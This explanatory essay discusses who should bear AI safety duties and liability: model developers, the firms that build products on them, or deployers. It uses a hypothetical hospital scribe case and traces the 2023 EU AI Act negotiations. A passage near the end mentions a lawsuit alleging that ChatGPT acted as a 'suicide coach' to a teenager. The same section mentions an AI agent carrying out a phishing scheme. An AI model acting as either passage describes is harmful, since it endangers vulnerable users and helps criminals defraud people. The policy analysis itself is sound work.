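# Who should carry AI safety obligations: the developers of general-purpose models or the companies that use them

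## The parties that build, adapt and use AI models, and the duties they can be given

A foundation model, which EU law calls a "general-purpose AI model", is one that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Other companies make many of the products that run on such a model. Software firms adapt the model or build it into applications, organisations such as banks and hospitals buy those applications, and employees, customers and patients are affected by their use. Lawmakers who want somebody to test these products, fit safeguards, report accidents or compensate the injured therefore have to choose among several parties, and the one that best understands the model usually knows least about the people affected.

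In a hypothetical medical case, a developer trains a language model, and a software firm adapts it into an AI scribe, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. A hospital buys the scribe. During an appointment, a patient mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell, but the draft note reads "no known drug allergies". The doctor, running late, signs it. Three weeks later, the same doctor relies on that note and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

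The patient is imaginary, but real products make errors of this type. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. They verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes, with clusters in allergy and medication details, among other places. The percentage depends heavily on the standard of review, and ranged from 28% to 97% on samples of the same notes as the researchers changed how strict the checker was. Healthwatch England, a patients' body, also found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

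### From the model to the patient

The upstream developer is the company that trains the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this work as collecting and cleaning data, pre-training on billions or trillions of examples, and then post-training, which refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The developer decides what goes into the training data, which requests the model should refuse, what tests it must pass before release and who can use it. The developer can offer access through an API, which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive text back. Alternatively, it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change without the developer's involvement.

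Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limitations and common failures of their models but do not know how others will use them. In the hospital case, the developer might well know that its model sometimes invents details when it summarises a long conversation, but it would not know that a doctor was about to prescribe based on one of those details.

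The software firm is a downstream developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses that term for anyone who modifies another party's foundation model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower data) or adding scaffolding (extra software that lets the model plan or use tools). In broader usage, the term also covers firms that build a product around an unmodified model.

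Either way, the firm turns a model into a system, and much of the dispute over duties depends on the difference between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The scribe is also a system. It needs speech-to-text software, a language model that turns the text into a note, instructions and a template for the note, and a connection to the patient's record.

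An error can enter at any of these points. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, traces some errors to the transcript, where software may attribute a statement to the wrong speaker and record a family member's illness as the patient's. Others arise when the model writes the note and completes a familiar clinical pattern too confidently. In the case of "No known drug allergies", the speech software may have missed the word "penicillin", or the language model may have produced a stock phrase despite a correct transcript.

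The firm decides which model to use, how to instruct it, what checks to run on the output and whether the doctor can see the transcript beside the note. It can test the finished product, which the model's developer cannot easily do, but it did not train the model and may lack the information to explain a failure. It also does not hear about every error. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback on one scribe in a large US hospital system, covering 50,123 consultations by 470 physicians. Only 55 of the physicians sent written comments, on fewer than 1% of consultations. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments. The other 415 physicians may have been satisfied, or they may have corrected mistakes without reporting them.

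The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. (Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model, and call the hospital a "user".) The hospital decides whether to buy the scribe, which clinics get it, how to train staff and how much time doctors have to check drafts. It knows its patients and routines, and it receives complaints and incident reports. It knows much less about how the product works internally. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any of the three scribes they audited, and without one a hospital could not easily tell whether the product had changed since last month. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders sent jointly with the medicines regulator, therefore tells boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance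 and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

The doctor decides whether to sign the note, and she is the only professional in the chain who heard the patient mention penicillin. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes clinicians professionally responsible for the information a scribe collects on their behalf. Some errors are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that in one Dutch-language clinic the software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". A plausible but wrong sentence about allergies is harder to catch, and the review of scribe technology warns that a fluent note may discourage the scrutiny it needs. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who use scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation. Doctors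 also differed in how much they corrected, with about 41% correcting nearly all of what the tool produced and 16% correcting a tenth of it or less.

The patient is at the end of the chain. Reed and colleagues call her the recipient, meaning someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. She did not choose the scribe or the model, and she may never read the note.

These are roles, and one company can hold several. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, gives the example of Google, which rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and offers its own Gemini application. The primer recommends regulating by role rather than by company. The hospital also takes on a little of the software firm's role if its staff write their own templates for the scribe's notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled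 ambient scribing products* advises hospitals to settle in the contract how such customising affects liability.

When the roles fall to separate companies, each tends to have limited visibility of the supply chain beyond the companies it contracts with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adopts the term "accountability horizon" for this limit. The hospital has a contract with the software firm, and the firm has one with the developer, but the hospital and the developer may have no dealings with each other. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the organisation at the end of the chain. Companies upstream may keep what they know confidential, or they may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from the way two components interact, in which case nobody could have found it by examining either one alone.

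### Duties before harm and payment after it

A safety obligation is a duty to do something before harm occurs. Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. The main obligations that a law, a standard or a contract can impose look like this in the hospital case:

- Testing can happen at every level. The developer can measure how often the model invents facts, the firm can run the whole scribe on recorded consultations, and the hospital can try it in one clinic first.
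- Documentation carries knowledge down the chain. The developer writes down what the model does badly, and the firm uses that to tell hospitals what the scribe is and is not for.
- Safeguards are built-in limits and checks, such as a warning when the note and the transcript disagree about an allergy. NHS England requires suppliers on its national register to include safeguards against misuse and against output that strays beyond the intended use.
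- Monitoring continues after the product is in use. NHS England wants hospitals to audit notes and to gather their own data independently of the manufacturer.
- Incident reporting means telling a regulator, or the next company up the chain, when something has gone wrong. It follows one harm or near miss, but its purpose is to prevent the next.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. English rules call for two of them: the supplier makes one for the product, under a standard known as DCB0129, and the hospital makes another for its own use of the product, under DCB0160.

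Which of these duties apply can depend on how a product is classified. In Britain, manufacturers of medical devices must by law report serious incidents to the regulator. But under guidance of July 2026, some AI scribes that only transcribe, summarise and draft for a clinician's review do not count as medical devices, so their makers do not have this reporting duty. Stanciuc counted 27 scribes in use, none of them regulated as a medical device.

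Obligations and liability overlap in practice. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Breaking an obligation can be expensive even if nobody gets hurt. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from developers that fail to report safety incidents or follow their own safety frameworks.

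Obligations and liability still differ in whom they burden and when. Companies first bear the cost of complying with an obligation, then usually pass it on to customers. Under liability, the victim bears the harm first and then has to seek compensation through a process that may be slow and uncertain. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable where harm is hard to reverse, but it requires somebody to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses. Liability lets courts and lawmakers learn from what happened, but only after people have been harmed.

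The law is unsettled for the patient in intensive care. NHS England describes liability for AI products as "largely uncharted", with few decided cases. If nobody can establish which party was at fault, or if the supplier lacks sufficient cover, the claim may default to the hospital trust, because a trust cannot delegate its duty of care to its patients. The trust could then try to recover the money from the supplier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that in the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, to manufacturers of defective components and software.

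### Four principles for choosing a party

Proposals for dividing up these duties rest, in different mixtures, on four principles.

The control principle assigns a duty to the party that can change whatever creates the hazard. Reed and colleagues describe the ordinary legal assumption that people who have control "can be held responsible for what they control". Legal theory has a related concept, the least-cost avoider, which is the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply.

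Under the knowledge principle, the duty falls on the party that knows how, where and on whom the model is used. This principle matters most for harms that depend on context, because only someone with that knowledge can recognise them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual split, in which model providers have more technical expertise and resources, while the companies that build and use systems understand the setting better.

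One reason to place duties on a small group of parties is that they are easier to supervise. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that in a concentrated industry, a regulator has fewer companies to watch, and each has more capacity to comply. By contrast, Williams and colleagues stress that downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread across the globe.

The profit principle makes those who earn money from an activity bear the cost of the harm it causes. Several parties may earn money from the same activity. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that a foundation model provider can also earn revenue from the computing power that downstream firms use for fine-tuning.

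The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) would make each party responsible for the tasks where it has enough information, capability or opportunity to act constructively, or substantially more of these than other parties. The same rule applies to upstream and downstream developers, so a party's duties depend on what it knows and can do.

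In the case of the missed allergy, the principles point to different parties. Control depends on where the error entered. If the speech software dropped the word "penicillin", the software firm could have fixed it. If the language model wrote a stock phrase over a correct transcript, the developer could have trained it to do so less often, though the firm could also have added a check, and the doctor had the last chance to stop the note. Knowledge of the use points to the hospital and the doctor, who knew that a later prescription might depend on this line of the record. Number points to the developer, since one model may underlie many products, each used at many hospitals. Profit points first to the firm that sold the scribe and then to the developer that sold the firm its model. The hospital may have gained as well, since the cardiology clinic that encountered "plant care" also measured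 about 30% less documentation time per outpatient visit.

Other harms produce less disagreement. If somebody asks a model for help in acquiring a chemical weapon, the danger is clear without much knowledge of the setting, and the developer can train the model to refuse. Control and number are then both reasons to place the duty on the developer, at least until a downstream party removes the refusal. If the software firm warns hospitals not to use its scribe when several people are speaking, and one hospital installs it in a busy children's clinic anyway, the hospital has both control over that decision and knowledge of the clinic.

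## The 2023 European dispute over duties for foundation models

The European Union's lawmakers had to choose among these parties when they wrote the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. They began with duties on particular uses of AI and gradually moved towards duties on the developers of foundation models. In November 2023, three governments tried to reverse this shift and nearly caused the whole law to fail.

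EU legislation of this kind starts with a proposal from the European Commission. The elected Parliament and the Council of national governments each decide what changes they want. Representatives of all three then negotiate a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months at a time, and several of these presidencies rewrote the rules for general-purpose AI.

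### From uses to models

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI by its use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe four categories: banned uses, high-risk uses subject to strict requirements, uses that require only some transparency, and everything else. Recruiting staff, for example, is a high-risk use. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) points out, were still little known to the public.

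That left a gap, because European product-safety law starts from a product's intended purpose. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares foundation models to plasticine and concludes that they fell outside the Act because nobody can list their purposes in advance. In the hospital case, the developer of the underlying language model would have had no intended purpose to declare, although the software firm would have declared one for its scribe.

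In 2021, under the Slovenian presidency, the Council first confirmed that general-purpose AI would stay outside the law until somebody put it to a regulated use. The French presidency then proposed certain duties for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and the Czech presidency proposed all the duties of a high-risk system. The governments settled on a milder position, which the Council of the EU (2022) announced on 6 December 2022. Some high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems, but only once a separate legal act had specified how, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

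OpenAI had launched ChatGPT six days earlier. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and the Parliament took this into account when writing its own position. Its members adopted the text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the legal network GALA (2023). A new Article 28b put duties directly on the developers of foundation models, regardless of the model's size or eventual use, and whether they sold access to it or gave it away under an open-source licence.

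The appendix to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reproduces the article. It would have required developers to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before release, with independent experts involved. Developers would also have had to examine their training data for bias, test the model extensively, run a quality management system, register the model in a public database, and give customers the documentation and instructions they needed to meet their own duties. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

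Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of the Parliament Axel Voss, called this a "holistic value chain" approach. Gstrein and colleagues explain that it aimed to deal with faults such as language bias early in development, regardless of the final application. In line with the control principle, Article 28b would have required the developer of the scribe's language model to look for invented details and reduce them before any software firm built on the model.

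Spain took over the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and proposed a compromise: transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones, according to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). After the trilogue of 24 October, agreement on tiers seemed close. The Parliament gave up its uniform duties, and the heaviest obligations would have fallen on a handful of mostly non-European companies. On 5 November, the presidency circulated a draft that would require developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks and submit to audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted to give the Commission up to 18 months after the law took effect to do so, while the Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

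The talks then broke down when France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models and the Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early because they saw nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing dates both events to 9 November. Zenner, who left the room with the Parliament's side, dated the walkout to Friday 10 November in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He recalled giving the Act a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance at that moment. By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to 50%.

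### What France, Germany and Italy proposed

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a short joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, which became public on 18 November. It was a "non-paper", an informal document that governments use to put forward a position for discussion.

Its premise is that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. The governments therefore wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems and leave models to codes of conduct. Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the rules would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. Of the four principles, this argument relies on knowledge of the use.

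The governments called their plan for models "mandatory self-regulation". The mandatory part was the model card, a document containing the information needed to understand how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. As examples, the governments listed the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Codes of conduct would cover the rest, and could follow the principles that the G7 countries had drawn up for AI developers in their Hiroshima process.

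The proposed enforcement was light. An AI governance body "could" write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public. The governments proposed no sanctions at first. A system of sanctions could follow after an observation period of unspecified length, but only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches. It would also require a further impact assessment.

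Under this plan, a developer had to disclose a fault but not necessarily repair it. If the developer in the hospital case had disclosed in its model card that the model sometimes invents details when it summarises long conversations, it would have met the one mandatory requirement, and the software firm would have had to deal with the problem. A code of conduct might have included further duties, because the governments also wanted codes to secure models against abuse, but they did not specify what the codes would contain.

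Some critics understated what the paper contained. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) described it as exempting foundation models "from regulation entirely". Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, wrote that there would be no external check and no sanctioning mechanism, although the governments allowed for both at a later stage. Bareis makes a stronger point in asking how a rule can be mandatory without sanctions, since there would have been none at least until the observation period ended. Voss objected that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which were exactly what the Parliament was asking for.

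The paper's premise that the risk lies in the application is also hard to reconcile with its request that developers provide bias studies and red-teaming results, since these concern the model before anyone has applied it.

The governments rejected tiers in a single sentence, without giving a reason. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* attributes this to their worry that customers would trust smaller European developers less if only the large, mainly American developers had to follow a code. Taylor Wessing reports a further objection, that tiers for models were a "regulation within regulation" and undermined an Act organised around the risks of how AI is used.

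### Developers against their customers

Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French start-up Mistral AI, argued against regulating the models themselves. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), a report of a conference on 4 October, he compared Mistral's models to a programming language and said that the people who build applications with them were responsible for safety. In November, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduced, he wrote: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that although criminals can write malware in C, the law bans the malware and does not regulate the language.

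Under this argument, as in the joint paper, the duty falls on the company that knows how the model will be used. The comparison works well for the missed allergy, where much depends on what the software firm built around the model. It works less well for deliberate misuse. Someone who writes malware in C has to supply the expertise, whereas a capable language model may supply some of it, and its developer can train it to refuse.

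Aleph Alpha, a German developer, joined two other companies and the European AI Forum in a statement on the Spanish tiers on 24 October. American and Chinese rivals already had more money, data and computing power. Aleph Alpha's main worry, which Mistral shared, was that strict European rules would widen this gap just as the two companies were catching up. This argument about competition rests on none of the four principles. It would favour sparing European developers from duties even where they were best able to prevent a harm.

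The wider industry mostly took the same side. On 17 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that BDI and MEDEF, the main German and French business federations, had written a letter opposing the two-tier approach. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) followed six days later, with more than thirty signatories from the digital industry. The signatories wanted the Act to concentrate on high-risk uses, require only transparency from model developers, and let companies allocate responsibilities among themselves. They also argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact".

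Their most concrete figure, taken from the Commission's data, was that a company of 50 employees could face costs of well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market. But the firm selling the product bears that cost, and exempting the developer of the underlying model from obligations would not reduce it. The small firm's costs could rise if it then had to investigate faults in a model it had not trained.

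In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance warned that large model providers, if left to regulate themselves, would shift compliance work onto the small companies that build on their models. The Alliance represents more than 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023). It also cited research suggesting that up to 58% of AI systems might count as high-risk under the original definition, so the work could have fallen to many small firms.

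The Alliance therefore wanted an outside body to assess very large models before release, which would handle compliance "at the source". This argument appeals to control and also favours burdening few companies. The Alliance agreed with the three governments that the law should in general regulate applications, and it welcomed lighter treatment for models from start-ups and mid-sized firms. But it wanted an exception for models that dominate the market, identified by computing power, number of end users and number of business users. This approach would have spared small firms both as developers and as customers.

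The German AI Association (2023) acknowledged that it had members on both sides of the dispute. Its more than 400 members included developers of foundation models and many small companies that used them. In its statement of 30 November, it sided with the three governments on the main point, that the Act should focus on high-risk applications, and it opposed tiers based on computing power. In July, it had accepted transparency and data duties for foundation models, provided they were proportionate to the risk.

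Its November statement also explains how self-regulation could harm downstream members. Without adequate documentation of a model's capabilities, a company using it for a high-risk purpose would have to pay for its own safety measures, if it could devise any, and would still face a liability risk it could not manage. Some companies would give up on the technology, and others would buy from the largest developers, because only those could afford to promise to cover their customers' legal costs. European developers might therefore lose customers because of the exemption they were asking for. The Association ended up supporting a defined list of minimum duties for a defined set of developers, with an emphasis on information for downstream companies. This position applies the knowledge principle to both sides, since the company that applies the model is responsible for how it is used and the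 developer must share what only it knows about the model.

### The experts' case, and what compliance would cost

Most academics and civil society groups who spoke up wanted binding duties on developers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that weakening the Act or failing to pass it would be a "historic failure". Amnesty International accused the three governments of giving in to the technology industry. These critics mostly appealed to the purpose of the law and argued less about which party could best prevent a given harm.

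The Mozilla Foundation accepted that some risks come from the context of use, but held that others are built into the model during development, and that a small company integrating the model might be unable to fix them. It proposed tiered obligations, with waivers for small or non-profit developers of open-source models. Hacker (2023) argued in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that the developer is the least-cost avoider, because if the law leaves the developer out, every downstream company has to correct the same error separately, perhaps a thousand times over. That reasoning holds for errors that the developer can find and correct without knowing the use, but not for an error that comes from one hospital's template or speech software.

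Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) proposed disclosure duties for all commercial developers and stricter duties, including outside audits and incident reporting, for models with a demonstrated impact on society. It argued that disclosure should be required because only the developer has much of the information, and downstream firms often lack the bargaining power to obtain it by contract. CRFM presented the proposal as a compromise that the negotiators might accept, not as its ideal law.

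They then challenged developers who complained about cost to name the items that were too expensive, and estimated the costs themselves. They rated 13 of the 16 disclosures in their proposed transparency report as "minimal cost", because developers already know details such as the size of their model, the computing power they used and the uses they permit. The other three would bring "some cost": describing the sources of the training data, summarising that data, and setting out the known risks with the steps taken against them. These informal judgements exclude the cost of legal staff, although the researchers conceded that disclosing data sources might call for legal review because it could expose a developer to lawsuits. They did not estimate costs for the stricter tier.

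The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's much heavier Article 28b. For a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), it budgeted €362,500 for internal testing by five extra staff over three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. It put the total at 1.34% of the investment needed to build such a model. For a model trained with a hundred times as many operations, the share fell to 0.07%.

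The percentages depend on a generous estimate of the investment. The Future Society assumed labour costs of €41 million for every model, based on half of OpenAI's spending on staff in 2022, and a smaller company would spend far less. Leaving out labour would raise the 1.34% to roughly 4%, which is still modest. A bigger limitation is that all six companies it counted at this scale were American or Chinese. Hacker used the study to argue that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could also afford basic safety work, but the study contains no estimate for smaller models, for which fixed costs such as documentation would be a larger share of the investment. The two analyses make it hard to believe that compliance would have crippled the largest developers, but they do less to rebut the European start-ups' complaint.

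### Did national champions drive the reversal?

Many observers believed that France and Germany changed their positions to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Taylor Wessing and Bareis state this as fact, while the Future of Life Institute writes that it was "presumably" the aim.

There is decent circumstantial evidence that domestic commercial interests shaped the French and German position. IAPP reported that the two countries based their push on the argument that homegrown companies such as Mistral would suffer, and their joint paper calls for rules that allow "European players" to emerge. Meyer reports that the German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, which had funding from the industrial groups SAP and Bosch, and that co-founder Cédric O handled Mistral's lobbying. O was a close ally of President Macron and had been France's digital minister until the previous year.

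Concern for national companies was clearly part of the governments' case, but it remains unproven that lobbying by two start-ups was decisive. Meyer says only that the motives were "likely" domestic rather than sympathy for American firms. Large business federations were pressing for the same outcome, and the Council itself had started in 2021 from the idea of regulating only applications. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, defended that idea in general terms as a condition for playing "in the top AI league". Italy signed the paper too, although nobody has pointed to an Italian company with a comparable stake. The tiers would also have placed their heaviest duties on American developers, so a government that only wanted to shield its start-ups from immediate costs had some reason to accept them.

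### From the compromise texts to the December deal

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, one day after the joint paper became public. It kept tiers but softened the duties. All developers would produce model cards, those whose models posed a "systemic risk" would accept additional monitoring, and codes of practice would give the details. The text mentioned no sanctions. IAPP (2023) reported that Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state leading the talks for the Council, was open to changing the rules on models as long as the transparency duties survived. Negotiators discussed the text on 21 November and met again on 27 November, but they made no progress on foundation models at the second meeting, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

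The next day, the Spanish presidency sent the governments a fuller version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Every developer would have to evaluate its model, document it and inform the companies building on it. Two thresholds would help identify models with systemic risk: more than 10^26 FLOP of training, or at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The training threshold was very lenient, since The Future Society knew of no model that large and estimated that GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much compute. The codes also had a different function than in the joint paper. A developer had to show that it was meeting its legal duties, either by following an approved code or in some other way.

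The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. The negotiators settled the rules for models in a first session that lasted 22 hours, then returned on Friday to argue mainly about police use of facial recognition and national security. They reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December.

The Parliament obtained binding duties for developers, backed by fines, but the duties were much lighter than those in its June text. Developers must provide technical documentation, respect copyright law and summarise their training content. Spain's tiers survived, and developers of models above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP must also evaluate and attack-test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. France, Germany and Italy kept their codes, but as a way of complying with the law instead of a replacement for it. Their own developers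 faced light duties. Hacker could name only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above the threshold, and Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports that open-source models below it were exempt from most of the duties. Downstream companies won a right to information about the models they build on, which had been the German AI Association's main request, but small firms did not get the outside assessment of dominant models that the DIGITAL SME Alliance had wanted. Hacker, who had argued for safety testing of all foundation models, called the minimum duties "extremely toothless", while Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that it "moderately welcomes" the result.

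## The case for placing duties on those who put models to use

France, Germany and Italy based their joint paper on the premise that the risks of AI lie in its application, but defended it only briefly. Other writers, who have made the case more carefully, would place duties mainly on deployers and on firms that design a product for one particular use, because these parties know what the output will be used for. Lawmakers can then ban a harmful use without restricting others. They can also rely on authorities that have supervised medicine, finance or employment for decades.

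### Harms that depend on context

Curl and Rozenshtein sort harms by how much someone needs to know about the circumstances to recognise them. A context-independent harm is apparent from the output alone. Their example is child sexual abuse material, which is harmful no matter who produces it or why. To recognise a context-dependent harm, someone must know how, where and on whom people are using the model. An invented speech by a politician, for instance, may be misinformation or satire, depending on how it is distributed and how the audience takes it.

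A language model may write "no known drug allergies" in a patient's notes. That sentence is correct for many patients but dangerous for one who told her doctor she is allergic to penicillin. The model's developer cannot tell the two cases apart by reading the sentence, but the doctor who heard her can.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument from context in *AI safety is not a model property*. They hold that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it will operate. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the criminal never shows to the model. A developer could therefore be sure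 that the model never wrote a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails at all, including honest marketing.

The same problem arises with disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for a false statement, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context separately. This does not require breaking the model's safeguards, so stronger safeguards would not prevent it.

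It is less clear which party should have the duty instead. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences at the places where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Email providers, which run those defences, are neither the developer nor the deployer of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that whoever hosts a model should monitor it for misuse and report what they find. An analyst who can look back over hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model screening a single request. For a model that customers reach through an API, the host is often the developer.

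The essay is mainly about misuse and presents its argument as weaker for accidents. It sets aside harm from relying on flawed medical or legal advice, and accepts that studying models makes sense in those cases. The missed allergy is more like those cases than like phishing, especially if the language model wrote its stock phrase despite a correct transcript.

The phishing argument also depends on the model seeing only a fragment of the scheme. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on its own, might write the email, build the fake page and collect the passwords. It would have most of the context that the email-writing model lacked, and its developer could train it to refuse, though a careful criminal could still divide the work among several accounts. A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in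 the system or its setting, and that ruling out either kind is unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since broadened their position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling advanced AI "transformative" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they still expected human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects arrive. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, is only one part. They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected part, to become central. This position gives work on the model a larger role than the title of the 2024 essay suggests, although that essay also described testing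 and aligning models as useful.

### Precise rules and blunt ones

Even if lawmakers could identify all dangerous capabilities, restricting them would still be a problem because most capabilities also have good uses. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that interventions become blunter the further upstream they are. Export controls on advanced chips constrain medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. A platform further downstream can forbid customers to make political advertisements with its AI tools without restricting political speech in general.

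They use "upstream" to mean chips, cloud computing and data, and count model developers as downstream, along with the companies that deploy applications. They therefore do not directly rank developers against deployers, but their reasoning extends to that comparison. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help one user make a bioweapon or another develop a vaccine. If the developer removes that ability, both users lose it, whereas a research institute that offers the model to its own staff can check who they are and what they are working on.

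Two American state measures on emotional support show the difference between regulating a use of AI and regulating the model. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy. The ban applies to the service, not the underlying model, so a licensed therapist can still use AI for administrative work such as drafting notes. A bill proposed in Tennessee in 2026 would instead make it a felony to train a model to support users emotionally, for example in open-ended conversation. That would affect almost any general chatbot, whoever used it and for whatever purpose.

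The Illinois ban works best against a company that offers therapy. It is harder to apply when someone confides in an ordinary chatbot, because nobody has to call the conversation therapy. Such conversations can also be dangerous. Curl and Rozenshtein mention a lawsuit in which the parents of a sixteen-year-old allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach".

Rules on uses can also be too broad. Federal courts blocked laws in Hawaii and California against deceptive AI-generated election material, because the laws could have deterred parody and satire. Targeting uses allows lawmakers to describe the harmful use accurately, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

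Supporters of use-based rules also expect them to last longer than rules for models. During the negotiations over the EU AI Act, CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, led 15 industry groups in arguing that strict requirements for AI's "basic building blocks" would become outdated. The thresholds lawmakers use to identify powerful models need revision as training methods change, while a rule against discrimination in hiring can stay the same whichever model an employer uses.

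In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) adds that rules based on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new applications, and favours rules specific to each use over generic ones. That approach is reasonable where the harm is small enough to learn from, but poor where a single failure could be catastrophic.

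### Authorities and firms that know the field

A regulator of one defined use can measure whether its rules work. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest it could set a maximum error rate for medical diagnosis or a limit on bias in hiring, and then check real-world data. The United States already has agencies for medical products, road safety, employment discrimination and securities, and they have staff, testing procedures and enforcement powers. These agencies can often apply existing law to AI without waiting for a new statute.

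The companies that regulators supervise also have relevant expertise. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited this expertise in 2024 when he argued against the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. The US Senate bill would have made AI providers liable when customers used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

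Solowey asked who the least-cost avoider would be. A broker or investment adviser that uses a general model already employs staff to comply with securities law, so it can probably prevent a violation more cheaply than the model's developer. Solowey extended the argument to individuals without legal training. Someone planning a particular transaction can pay for advice about it, while the AI provider would need a programme to guard against every possible violation by every customer.

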